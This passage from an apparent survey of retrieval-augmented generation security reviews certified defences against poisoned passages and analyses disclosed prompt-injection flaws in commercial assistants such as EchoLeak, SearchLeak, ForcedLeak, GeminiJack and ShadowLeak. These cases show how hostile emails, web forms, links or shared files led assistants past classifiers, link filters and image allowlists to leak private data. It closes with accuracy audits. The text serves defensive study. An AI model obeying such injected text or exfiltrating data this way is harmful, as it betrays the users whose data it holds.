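Xiang and colleagues' main results assume a weaker attacker, who can add passages but not alter existing ones. Adding m passages pushes out the m lowest-ranked, so A's lead among the remaining k − m must exceed m for A to win. If the three lowest-ranked passages in the example are the one for B and the two without an answer, A still wins 7–3 against three planted passages. If the three lowest-ranked passages all support A, the result is again a 4–4 tie. Certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 71% to 59% when the attacker could alter one passage instead of adding one.

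Voting does not work for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG handles free text in two ways. One extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold. The model then answers the question using these keywords, without the passages.

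Xiang and colleagues certify the result by working out which keywords will always reach the threshold, which never can, and which the attacker could push either way. They run the model on every combination of the undecided keywords and take the worst score. They treat questions with more than 15 undecided keywords as uncertified. With ten passages and the default settings for short answers, the threshold is never above two answers, so two planted passages that agree could put any word on the list. Raising the threshold prevents this but also discards more keywords from genuine passages.

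The other method builds the answer one token at a time, adding up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage separately. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so m malicious passages can change the lead of one token over another by at most m. If A and B are now the summed probabilities of the top two tokens from the clean passages, the attacker cannot change the choice when:

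A − B > η + m

The operator sets the margin η. When the lead is no larger than η, the system uses the token the model would have chosen without any passages.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B with ten passages, one of them malicious. RobustRAG used voting for the multiple-choice questions and keywords for the rest.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
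|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA (news questions), multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

When Xiang and colleagues tried a prompt injection on the short-answer news questions, RobustRAG answered 64% correctly and ordinary RAG 1%. The certified 34% is a lower bound, so RobustRAG's accuracy against the best possible attack on these questions is between 34% and 64%. Each question set had only 100 questions, and there were 50 biographies. A language model scored the biographies, so for that task the proof guarantees only the score that model would give the worst answer.

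### What the guarantee costs and where it stops

Ten short calls to a model take less than ten times as long as one long call, because each short call reads only one passage. Xiang and colleagues found RobustRAG 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than ordinary RAG. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured a larger difference on Natural Questions, 3.15 seconds per question compared with 0.49.

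Reading passages separately also lowers accuracy when an answer needs two of them. If one passage names a film's director and another gives that person's birthplace, neither alone shows where the film's director was born. On HotpotQA, which has questions of this kind, Quan and colleagues found that RobustRAG with Mistral-7B was 57% accurate without an attack, compared with 73% for an undefended system. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also recorded 57% for RobustRAG with that model, but only 55% for their undefended system. Four of the five comparisons in the two papers still show a clear loss. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but did not test this.

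Voting among passages cannot help when the attacker fills most of the top k. RobustRAG's certified accuracy drops to zero when five of ten passages are malicious, so its proof gives no guarantee against the main PoisonedRAG attack, which filled nearly every place. The same limit probably explains why RobustRAG barely helped in Yang and colleagues' reranking tests, where the attacker planted five texts for a context of five passages. A single planted text, as in CorruptRAG, is much closer to what the proof covers.

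There may also be few legitimate passages that bear on a question. In the adoption-leave example, the current policy gives 16 weeks, the old one gives 12, and the payroll guide may not give a number. If the model answers from each passage separately, the vote is tied 1–1 even without an attack.

A certificate also does not make the sources true. If seven of ten honest pages repeat the same mistake, the vote protects that mistake as firmly as it would a correct answer. The limit m applies to passages, not people, so one person with four websites may supply four of them. The guarantee also applies to only one question at a time. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 papers on attacks had wider targets, such as all future questions about a topic, but only two of 56 papers on defences did.

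### Later designs and their assumptions

Several later papers prove theorems about designs meant to be faster or more accurate than RobustRAG. They include *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) and *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which describes the RAGuard filter. The middle column of the table gives the mathematical results, and the last column gives the assumptions they depend on. Deciding whether those assumptions hold for a real product takes engineering judgement.

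| Design | What the theorem establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A minimum score for each test question | At most m passages are malicious |
| ReliabilityRAG | The system very probably selects no malicious passage, if k is large enough | At most a fifth are malicious, and a contradiction detector rarely errs |
| RAGSentinel | The system keeps half the passages, all of them clean | Fewer than half are malicious, and those stand out to a model the attacker cannot access |
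| PRA-RAG | The passages' combined embedding turns by no more than a stated angle | Most small sets of passages are clean |
| RAGuard | A minimum accuracy over many questions | The model answers correctly whenever most passages are clean |

ReliabilityRAG, which shares three authors with RobustRAG, also starts by answering from each passage separately. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, settling ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. It gives the model the original text of all the passages in that set, so the model can again combine evidence across passages. With Llama-3.2-3B and no attack, ReliabilityRAG's biographies scored 73 out of 100 and RobustRAG's scored 56. With an injection in the top-ranked passage, the scores were 71 and 53.

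Its theorem is harder to satisfy than the results suggest. If ε is the chance that the detector wrongly sees a contradiction between two honest answers, the theorem requires:

ε < μ / (k − m), with μ below ½

With two malicious passages among ten, ε must be under 0.5 / 8, or about 6%. With four among 20, the limit is about 3%. Shen and colleagues report that their detector was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Its error rate may well be lower on short answers to the same question, but the theorem takes that rate as given. A planted passage might also avoid contradicting the others, for example by adding a product to a list of recommendations.

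The two teams also disagree about whether a defence should rely on search rankings. Xiang and colleagues do not treat a passage's rank as evidence of reliability, because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent two decades fighting such manipulation and that a defence should use the resulting rankings. In a version of their system that draws on 50 passages, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on news questions fell from 77% to 69% when the attack was in the top-ranked passage, and did not fall when it was in the last. Relying on rank seems reasonable for web search, but a company's internal search engine has no comparable history of resisting attackers.

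RAGSentinel looks for planted passages by measuring how each passage changes a separate model's internal state. That model reads the question alone and then with each passage, and RAGSentinel drops the passages whose effect is far from that of the majority. With Mistral-7B and one planted passage in ten, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA from 60% to 9%. RobustRAG cut it to 30% and took about three times as long. But Quan and colleagues acknowledge that a false passage need not stand out. Their theorem assumes that it does, whereas RobustRAG's holds for any text written by an attacker who knows the whole system.

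PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 for RobustRAG in the same tests. It compares small sets of passages and averages the embeddings of a set that lies close to most of the others. With eight passages in sets of three, one planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 possible sets clean, but two leave only 20, which breaks the condition that most sets be clean. With Mistral-7B, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 3% of HotpotQA questions against PRA-RAG and 24% against RobustRAG, but PRA-RAG's accuracy under attack was 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

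The limit that Tan and colleagues guarantee on the angle between the clean and attacked embeddings is also large, and no theorem connects that angle to whether the answer is right. On Natural Questions, the limit for Mistral-7B under PoisonedRAG averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which would allow the cosine similarity between the embeddings to fall to 0.33.

RAGuard shows that a valid-looking bound can be practically empty. If x is the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned and get past the filter, the theorem guarantees:

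accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−ck), where c = x(½ − x)² / 3

The value of c peaks at 1/162, when x = 1/6. With ten passages, the guaranteed accuracy is then 1 − exp(−10/162), or about 6%. As the filter improves and x approaches zero, the guarantee also approaches zero, although real accuracy should rise. The calculation also starts from the share of poisoned texts in the whole corpus, which poorly predicts how many reach the context, as the PoisonedRAG experiment showed.

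All these designs except RAGuard's bound start from the retrieved passages. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) instead gives a condition under which the retriever keeps poisoned documents out. Xiang and colleagues had called for work on retrieval because a limit on m would be more realistic if fewer planted passages reached the top k.

### Instructions and data in one text

A limit on the number of malicious passages may offer little protection if a single one can take control of the model. A conventional database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so nothing in the name can run as a command. A language model receives commands and retrieved text in the same stream, and the template's labels are only more text in it. Tran and colleagues warn that the model may therefore mistake retrieved text for a command. On this view, training and warnings can make such failures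 rarer but cannot create a firm boundary between the two.

Experiments support the practical part of this argument. Shen and colleagues tested InstructRAG, which asks the model to reason about which passages are useful before it answers. One injected passage at the top of the results cut its accuracy on news questions from 66% to 7% with Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 68% to 56% with GPT-4o-mini. The damage evidently depends heavily on the model. The model receives all the parts of its input as one text, but nobody has proved from this that no model could learn to keep them apart. The advice to assume that models will sometimes fail is an engineering judgement, and this evidence supports it.

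The best defense is to limit what a hidden instruction can affect if the model follows it, as RobustRAG does for answers. An injected passage can control the response generated from it, but that response contributes only one vote, one set of keywords or one bounded list of probabilities to the final answer. The proof makes no assumptions about what the passage contains, so it covers instructions as well as false statements. In tests with Llama-2-7B, RobustRAG reduced the injection's success rate on short-answer news questions from 97% to 12%.

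ReliabilityRAG gives up part of this protection to write better long answers. If its selection step lets a malicious passage through, the final model call puts that passage back in the same context as the benign ones. PRA-RAG describes its defence as mainly for planted falsehoods, not prompt injection.

These theorems cover the system's answers but not the actions it takes while producing them. If the model could send email while reading each passage separately, one malicious passage would be enough to leak a user's messages, and the later vote could not undo the leak. An operator can prevent this by giving the model no tools while it reads untrusted text. This restriction is easy to apply to a system that searches once and answers, but much harder to apply to an agent, whose next action is supposed to depend on what it has just read.

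## Vulnerability reports from commercial products

An assistant with no tool for sending messages can still leak data if the program that displays its answers contacts outside servers. In 2025, security researchers showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak a user's private data in this way after a stranger sent the user an email, even if the user never opened it. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed it. Researchers found more leaks in Copilot in 2026, and other vendors have fixed similar flaws.

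Vulnerability reports concern finished products with their safeguards running, unlike most experiments on poisoning and extraction. Typically, a researcher finds a flaw, tells the vendor privately and publishes an account once the vendor has fixed it. Many flaws also get a CVE number in a public international catalogue, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak.

### How EchoLeak got past each safeguard

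A team at Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, discovered the EchoLeak vulnerability and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The attacker needed only the email address of an employee who used Copilot. The email could come from any sender, and as far as the team knew, no setting available to administrators at the employee's company would have prevented the attack.

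The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft runs to keep injected instructions away from the model. The email read like ordinary business correspondence, and the classifier let it through. Ravia points out that this kind of check is hard to get right because real emails are full of instructions to their recipients, and there are too few good examples of real injections to train a classifier well.

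When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, the retriever added text from the email to the context alongside the user's files and messages. The permission filter did not separate the stranger's text from the company's confidential documents, because the user was allowed to read both.

The model then followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive material from the rest of the context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Similarly, ordinary software should not let a program with few privileges use those of a more powerful one. In this case, an outsider could use an employee's access by sending them an email.

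*EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), explains how the attack got the data out of the company. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack placed the data in the web address of an image. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and the request includes the full address.

Microsoft had two safeguards against such leaks. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed some forms of link. The Copilot page also let the browser load images only from an approved list of sites, mostly Microsoft's own. One Microsoft service on that list would fetch material from other addresses on request, so the browser contacted only an approved site, which passed the data on to the attacker.

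The researchers could also keep Copilot from citing the email. Microsoft advises users to review the sources of an answer, but in this case the list of sources would not have included the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the user would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

Ravia says the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's and company's names. The context can hold a lot of data, but not everything the user could open.

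The label "zero-click" can also mislead, because the attack required no mistake by the user but did require a relevant question. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that in Aim's demonstration video, the user asks Copilot about a subject mentioned in the email. The retriever also had to select the email, and the researchers improved their chances by covering several subjects that employees commonly ask about. One was leave of absence, so the question about adoption leave might well have triggered the attack. The researchers reported that Copilot retrieved the email for various topics, but did not say how often.

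### The timeline and the severity score

Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, but in May it found more security issues around the flaw. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, and the public announcement followed on 11 June. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that five months was unusually long. Part of that time went to involving the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the flaw to them, because it was so new.

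Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of none either. Microsoft is in the best position to know because it runs the service, but its statement does not describe how it checked. Customers would have found it hard to check for themselves because the browser's request went to a Microsoft address and would probably have looked like normal Copilot use in their network records.

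News reports often quoted EchoLeak's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that this was Microsoft's own score and that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave the flaw 7.5. Both used version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which adds a number for the damage an attack can do to a number for how easy the attack is. If the damage extends beyond the part of the system that has the flaw, the formula also multiplies the total by 1.08:

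Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

NVD: 3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

Both scores include 3.9 for ease because the assessors agreed that the attack was simple and needed neither an account nor any action by the user. Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond Copilot itself and that an attacker might be able to alter some data, but the NVD accepted neither point. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether Copilot crosses a security boundary when it leaks files it was already allowed to read. Neither score measures how likely an attack is.

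Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application built around a language model. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows such flaws, describes it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. EchoLeak was new in a narrower sense than Ravia claims, because earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant to the malicious material or gave the attacker only limited data.

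### What had changed a year later

Microsoft announced another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June 2026 in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Eleven days later, Varonis, the data security company that discovered the flaw, explained how it worked in *SearchLeak* (2026).

SearchLeak began with a link rather than a document. The victim had to click the link, which opened Copilot's search page and contained text that Copilot treated as instructions. Tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to stop it because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. After the click, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and wrote an answer with the stolen text in an image address, much as in EchoLeak.

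In the formula for a RAG system's response, r = G(i + D_k + q), the EchoLeak attacker wrote part of D_k, the retrieved passages, while the SearchLeak attacker wrote q, the question. SearchLeak was therefore not an indirect prompt injection in the strict sense, and screening the corpus for hidden instructions would not have stopped it. Retrieval contributed to the attack by supplying the private data.

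The safeguard on the output also failed differently, because Copilot displayed its answer while still writing it and converted it into harmless plain text only after finishing. By then, the browser had already requested the image. As before, an approved list limited where images could come from, but it included a different Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required a click, and it exploited different weaknesses in the software. As in EchoLeak, a model with the user's access acted on a stranger's text, and the browser sent out whatever the model had put in an image address. Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it named Reprompt, and was surprised that such links also worked in the version for companies.

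Varonis warns that SearchLeak could expose anything the user can open, from salary files to meeting notes. In Varonis's worked example, the attack took the subject line of one email. Even that can be serious, because companies often put one-time login codes in subject lines.

The severity ratings for SearchLeak are even harder to reconcile than those for EchoLeak. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, which is medium on the standard scale. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), the NVD scored it 7.5, which is what the formula gives if the attack needs no click. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak and that its technical impact was total. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* shows that CISA judged SearchLeak not automatable and its impact partial. CISA's ratings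 seem to reflect the practical difference between the two flaws better, because an attacker can send thousands of emails but cannot make the recipients click.

The team that found EchoLeak, now known as Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks that required no click in December 2026, under the name ReLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that each began with an email that the target did not have to open. Copilot retrieved the email when the user made an ordinary request, and data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, the first about 16 months after it had dealt with EchoLeak.

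### A web form and a shared document

Besides sending email, outsiders can reach a company's assistant by getting text into places that look more like the company's own records. Noma Security, another AI security company, found examples of this in Salesforce and Google products in 2025.

Salesforce's Agentforce product lets companies build assistants that work with customer records. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their public websites so that potential customers can leave their details. In the attack that Noma named ForcedLeak, an outsider wrote instructions into such a form, and Salesforce stored them as a sales lead. When an employee later asked the assistant about that lead, the assistant could follow the instructions and leak other customer data. The flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with the web form enabled, according to The Hacker News (2025).

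A defence that marks emails from outside senders as untrusted would have missed this text, because the form had saved the attacker's words in the company's own customer database. A deployer who wants to track untrusted text therefore has to record its origin when it enters the system and keep that label on every later copy.

The data could leave Salesforce because its list of trusted web addresses still included an expired domain that an attacker could take over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing the list for Agentforce. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, Salesforce acknowledged it three days later and enforced the list on 8 September, and Noma published on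 25 September. The fix took 42 days, much less than Microsoft needed for EchoLeak.

Google's Gemini Enterprise searches a company's documents, email and calendars. In the attack Noma named GeminiJack, the attacker's instructions could be in a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, and an employee's routine search was enough to retrieve them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that administrators choose in advance which sources the system can search, and that every user's queries then draw on those sources. One shared document can therefore affect anyone whose search retrieves it.

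Noma found GeminiJack in June 2025 and told Google the same day. Google confirmed the report in August, and Noma published its account on 8 December. Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products.

| Case | Who could write the text | What the assistant could read | How data could leave | Fix |
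|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Anyone who could email an employee | The user's emails, files and chats | An image address, through an approved Microsoft service | Microsoft changed the service in May 2025 |
| SearchLeak (Copilot Search) | Anyone who could get an employee to click a link | The user's emails, calendar and files | An image address, through another approved Microsoft service | Microsoft changed the service by June 2026 |
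| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce) | Anyone who could fill in a public web form | Customer records | An image address on an expired but trusted domain | Salesforce secured the domain and enforced its list of trusted addresses |
| GeminiJack (Google Gemini Enterprise) | Anyone who could share a document or send an invitation or email | The Google Workspace sources that the company had connected | An image address on the attacker's server | Google changed retrieval and indexing and separated two products |

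Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. He applied it to EchoLeak and again to ForcedLeak (Willison, 2025), and it also fits SearchLeak and GeminiJack. Removing any one of the three elements stops this kind of theft, so the trifecta is a more useful guide for a deployer than the names of individual attacks.

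Attackers can also steal data without using images. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent visit a web address that contained the stolen data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring software might have recorded nothing, and blocking images in the browser would not have prevented the theft.

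### What a vulnerability report can establish

The reports are strong evidence that these failures were possible. EchoLeak bypassed an input classifier, a link filter and a browser policy in a product that companies were using, which no experiment on a test system could have shown. The vendors' responses also confirm that the flaws were real, since a company has little reason to change its product or publish a critical vulnerability over an attack that does not work.

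These reports do not show how often such an attack would succeed. Ravia does not say how many emails the team tried or what share of questions retrieved them. ShadowLeak's discoverers reported 100% success in repeated controlled tests, but they were testing a finished attack, so the figure leaves out earlier failed attempts, and real users may behave differently from testers. GCVE's record of EchoLeak lists a 7.2% chance of exploitation, but this is a forecast from a general system for software flaws, not a measured success rate. The forecast dates from November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

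Researchers also choose which products to study. Varonis has reported at least three attacks on versions of Copilot: Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch used both malicious links and tampering with the assistant's stored memory. Aim, later Cato, found EchoLeak and ReLeak. Copilot attracts this attention because it is widely used and holds valuable data, so the number of reports does not show whether it is less secure than its competitors. None of these reports concerns a legal research tool, which may mean that those tools are safer or only that fewer people have tried to break them.

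Commercial interests affect how companies describe the flaws. Ravia's report ends by offering Aim's protection against similar attacks, and Varonis invites readers to book a demonstration of its product. The vendors accepted the technical findings, so these interests are no reason to doubt them, but the broader claims call for caution. For example, Ravia writes that EchoLeak completely compromised the integrity of Copilot's data, but Microsoft rated the effect on integrity as low and the NVD rated it as none. Gruss may well have been sincere when he told Goldman that he "would be terrified" if he were leading a company introducing AI agents, but his company sold a remedy.

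Press coverage adds less independent evidence than its volume suggests. Reddy and Gujral's case study takes its account of the attack from Aim's report, and AIAIAI.FYI states that it checked its article on ReLeak against one source. Headlines can also make a demonstration look like a crime. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the hackers were Cato's researchers, who knew of no real attacks.

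The vendors' records are reliable on dates and status but contain little else. In its entry for SearchLeak, Microsoft describes the flaw in one sentence and says it has fully mitigated it. Microsoft gave the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, to EchoLeak, SearchLeak and at least two other flaws from 2026. One is CVE-2026-26129, in Microsoft's entry of that title, and another appears in GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026). Without an account from the discoverers, an outsider cannot tell whether these flaws were variants of one problem or unrelated.

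Even so, Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing them. Its customers had nothing to install, and the company explains that it publishes such entries only for transparency. A vendor that fixed the same flaws silently would look better in a count of published vulnerabilities.

### What the fixes show about the design

Fixing a flaw on the vendor's servers protects customers without requiring them to update. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected every customer this way before the public knew how the attack worked. With software that customers install, attackers can keep exploiting a flaw for months in companies that have not updated.

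The disadvantage is that customers can't see what changed, and researchers can't go back and test the old version. If a later update reintroduced the flaw, an attacker might be the first to notice. Microsoft's statement that it has fully mitigated a flaw is good evidence that the reported attack no longer works, but a slightly different one might still work.

Fixes also differ in how much of the problem they address. Salesforce's patches stop Agentforce from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to a company statement in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Blocking this route for leaking data would stop many attacks besides ForcedLeak, whatever their wording. But it does not stop the assistant from following instructions in a web form, so an attacker might still get it to give an employee a false answer.

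Google made a deeper design change in response to GeminiJack, altering the retrieval systems themselves. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Noma had called the flaw "an architectural weakness". Another Gemini flaw let the attacker's text in through the user's search history. Tenable says that Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model and continued to strengthen the related features. Withdrawing a model is quick, but it gives little indication of how the next model will behave when it reads the same text.

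The later leaks in Copilot are the best available evidence that Microsoft's early fixes did not remove the underlying weakness. ReLeak used the same entry point as EchoLeak, an unopened email that Copilot retrieved alongside private data. Two other changes may partly explain the later leaks: Copilot has gained new functions since 2025, each of which may add a way for data to leak, and more researchers are now looking. Nobody has published how many attempts failed, so attacks may also have become much harder, though still possible.

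Customers cannot always rely on the controls they are given, either. One ReLeak attack got data out despite a documented block on outgoing traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a similar problem with Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, which leaked data even when an organisation had restricted web search. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another flaw in Rovo that, much like SearchLeak, needed only one crafted link. Atlassian has fixed this flaw.

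Gruss argues that the basic flaw is mixing trusted and untrusted text in one process, and that vendors need either extra controls around the model or a new design that separates the two more clearly. The reports support his diagnosis of current products, but they cannot show whether a model could ever learn to keep instructions and data apart. Reddy and Gujral recommend never placing emails from outside senders directly beside a user's internal documents in the context. That would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also make the product less useful. For example, an employee might ask whether a supplier's emailed invoice matches the signed contract, and the answer would have to draw on both documents.

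## Audits of the answers that commercial products give

A retrieval-augmented product can give bad answers even when nobody is attacking it. Several teams have measured how often this happens by asking finished products questions from outside and grading the replies. In 2026, turning on web search made ChatGPT less accurate on two safety benchmarks. In 2024, legal research tools made a false statement or cited a source wrongly in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for a general model without retrieval.

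### ChatGPT with and without web search

Researchers usually measure a model's safety through its programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to the model directly. Most people use a chat page instead, where the company adds its own instructions, moderation and search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to the same 401 multiple-choice questions from ChatGPT's chat page and OpenAI's API, each with and without web search. Both ran GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for logged-out ChatGPT users. The team asked each question three times under each of the four conditions and collected all 4,812 responses within a week.

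About half the questions came from BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on social stereotypes. One describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab on Uber and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell. The other questions came from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety, with questions such as whether a paragraph is discriminatory. The researchers compared the option the model chose with the benchmark's answer.

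In the table, a question counts as inconsistent if the three runs did not all choose the same option.

| Benchmark and access | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Inconsistent, no search | Inconsistent, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, API | 81.9% | 77.8% | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| BBQ, chat page | 79.1% | 75.9% | 14.7% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench, API | 88.5% | 80.6% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| SafetyBench, chat page | 85.9% | 84.4% | 12.3% | 8.4% |

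Search lowered accuracy in every row. The largest drop, 7.9 points, was for the API on SafetyBench, where the share of wrong answers rose from 11.5% to 19.4%. On the chat page, which ordinary users see, accuracy dropped by only 1.5 and 3.2 points.

Published safety scores usually come from the API without search, so the most useful comparison for their readers is with the chat page when search is on. The chat page was 6.0 points less accurate on BBQ and 4.1 points less accurate on SafetyBench, so in both cases its users would get about a third more wrong answers than the score implies. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score would not correct for this, because the effect of search varied so much. Search even reversed the order on SafetyBench, where the API was more accurate than the chat page without search but less accurate with it.

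The benchmarks measure what happens when a product searches without needing to, so these results do not mean that search makes ChatGPT less accurate in general. A BBQ question contains everything needed to answer it, so a web page about older people and smartphones can only distract the model or reinforce the stereotype. Search is much more likely to help with a question about last week's news, and earlier research has found such gains.

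Repeated runs matter because a tester who runs each question once could record a right answer where the next user, who normally asks only once, gets a wrong one. With search on, the chat page gave inconsistent answers to about 42 of the 198 BBQ questions. Chance does not explain all the variation, because answers from the API and the chat page differed from each other 14% to 30% more often than the less consistent product's own answers differed across repeated runs.

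ChatGPT and the API also cited different sources. For a given question, only about 4% of the web addresses that either one cited in the text of its answers were cited by both. Researchers can therefore learn very little from an API test about which pages ChatGPT sends its users to.

ChatGPT declined to answer only six times, always on BBQ without search, and it never declined the same question in all three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That would be true of a dangerous request, but these six cases are weak evidence for it because the questions were about stereotypes and already offered "cannot be determined" as an option. The experiments with harmful questions give better evidence about refusals.

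The audit covers one model during one week, and its questions have fixed answers that the model may have seen in training. The score also doesn't account for who is asking, although *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) found that the same health or financial advice can be safe for one person and unsafe for another.

### Answers about the news

Encarnación and colleagues did not check whether the cited pages were reliable or supported the answers. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC checked both for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact.

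Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major inaccuracies appeared in 20%. At least 6% of answers had both faults, since the two figures add up to 51% and only 45% of answers had a significant problem. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

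The graders worked for broadcasters, which compete with answer services for audiences and so had an interest in the result. The study shows that products with retrieval often misreported the news in 2025, but it did not test the same models without search, so it cannot show whether retrieval made their answers better or worse.

### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

In the spring of 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested the strong claims that legal publishers were making for their products. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up. The audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), also included a model without retrieval. The products have since changed, so the error rates are out of date, but the study is still useful because the team graded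 every answer by hand and looked for the causes of the errors.

The researchers tested three products. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only the company's practical guides. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

The test used 202 questions. Eighty covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as a recent change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. The team publicly registered the questions before the test so that nobody could suspect it of picking ones the tools got wrong. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them (a kappa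 of 0.77).

The researchers counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and cited valid support. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, did not address the question or gave no citation for its main claims. It was hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and gives the percentage of the rest that were hallucinated.

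| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

The GPT-4 figures are as given in AI for Lawyers' *Trust But Verify*, a summary of the study.

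Lexis+ AI improved most clearly on GPT-4. It answered accurately more often and hallucinated less than half as often. Practical Law's low hallucination rate is misleading because the tool gave few complete answers, and nearly half of those were hallucinated. Westlaw's tool, which appeared to be built on GPT-4, hallucinated less often than GPT-4 alone but was also accurate less often.

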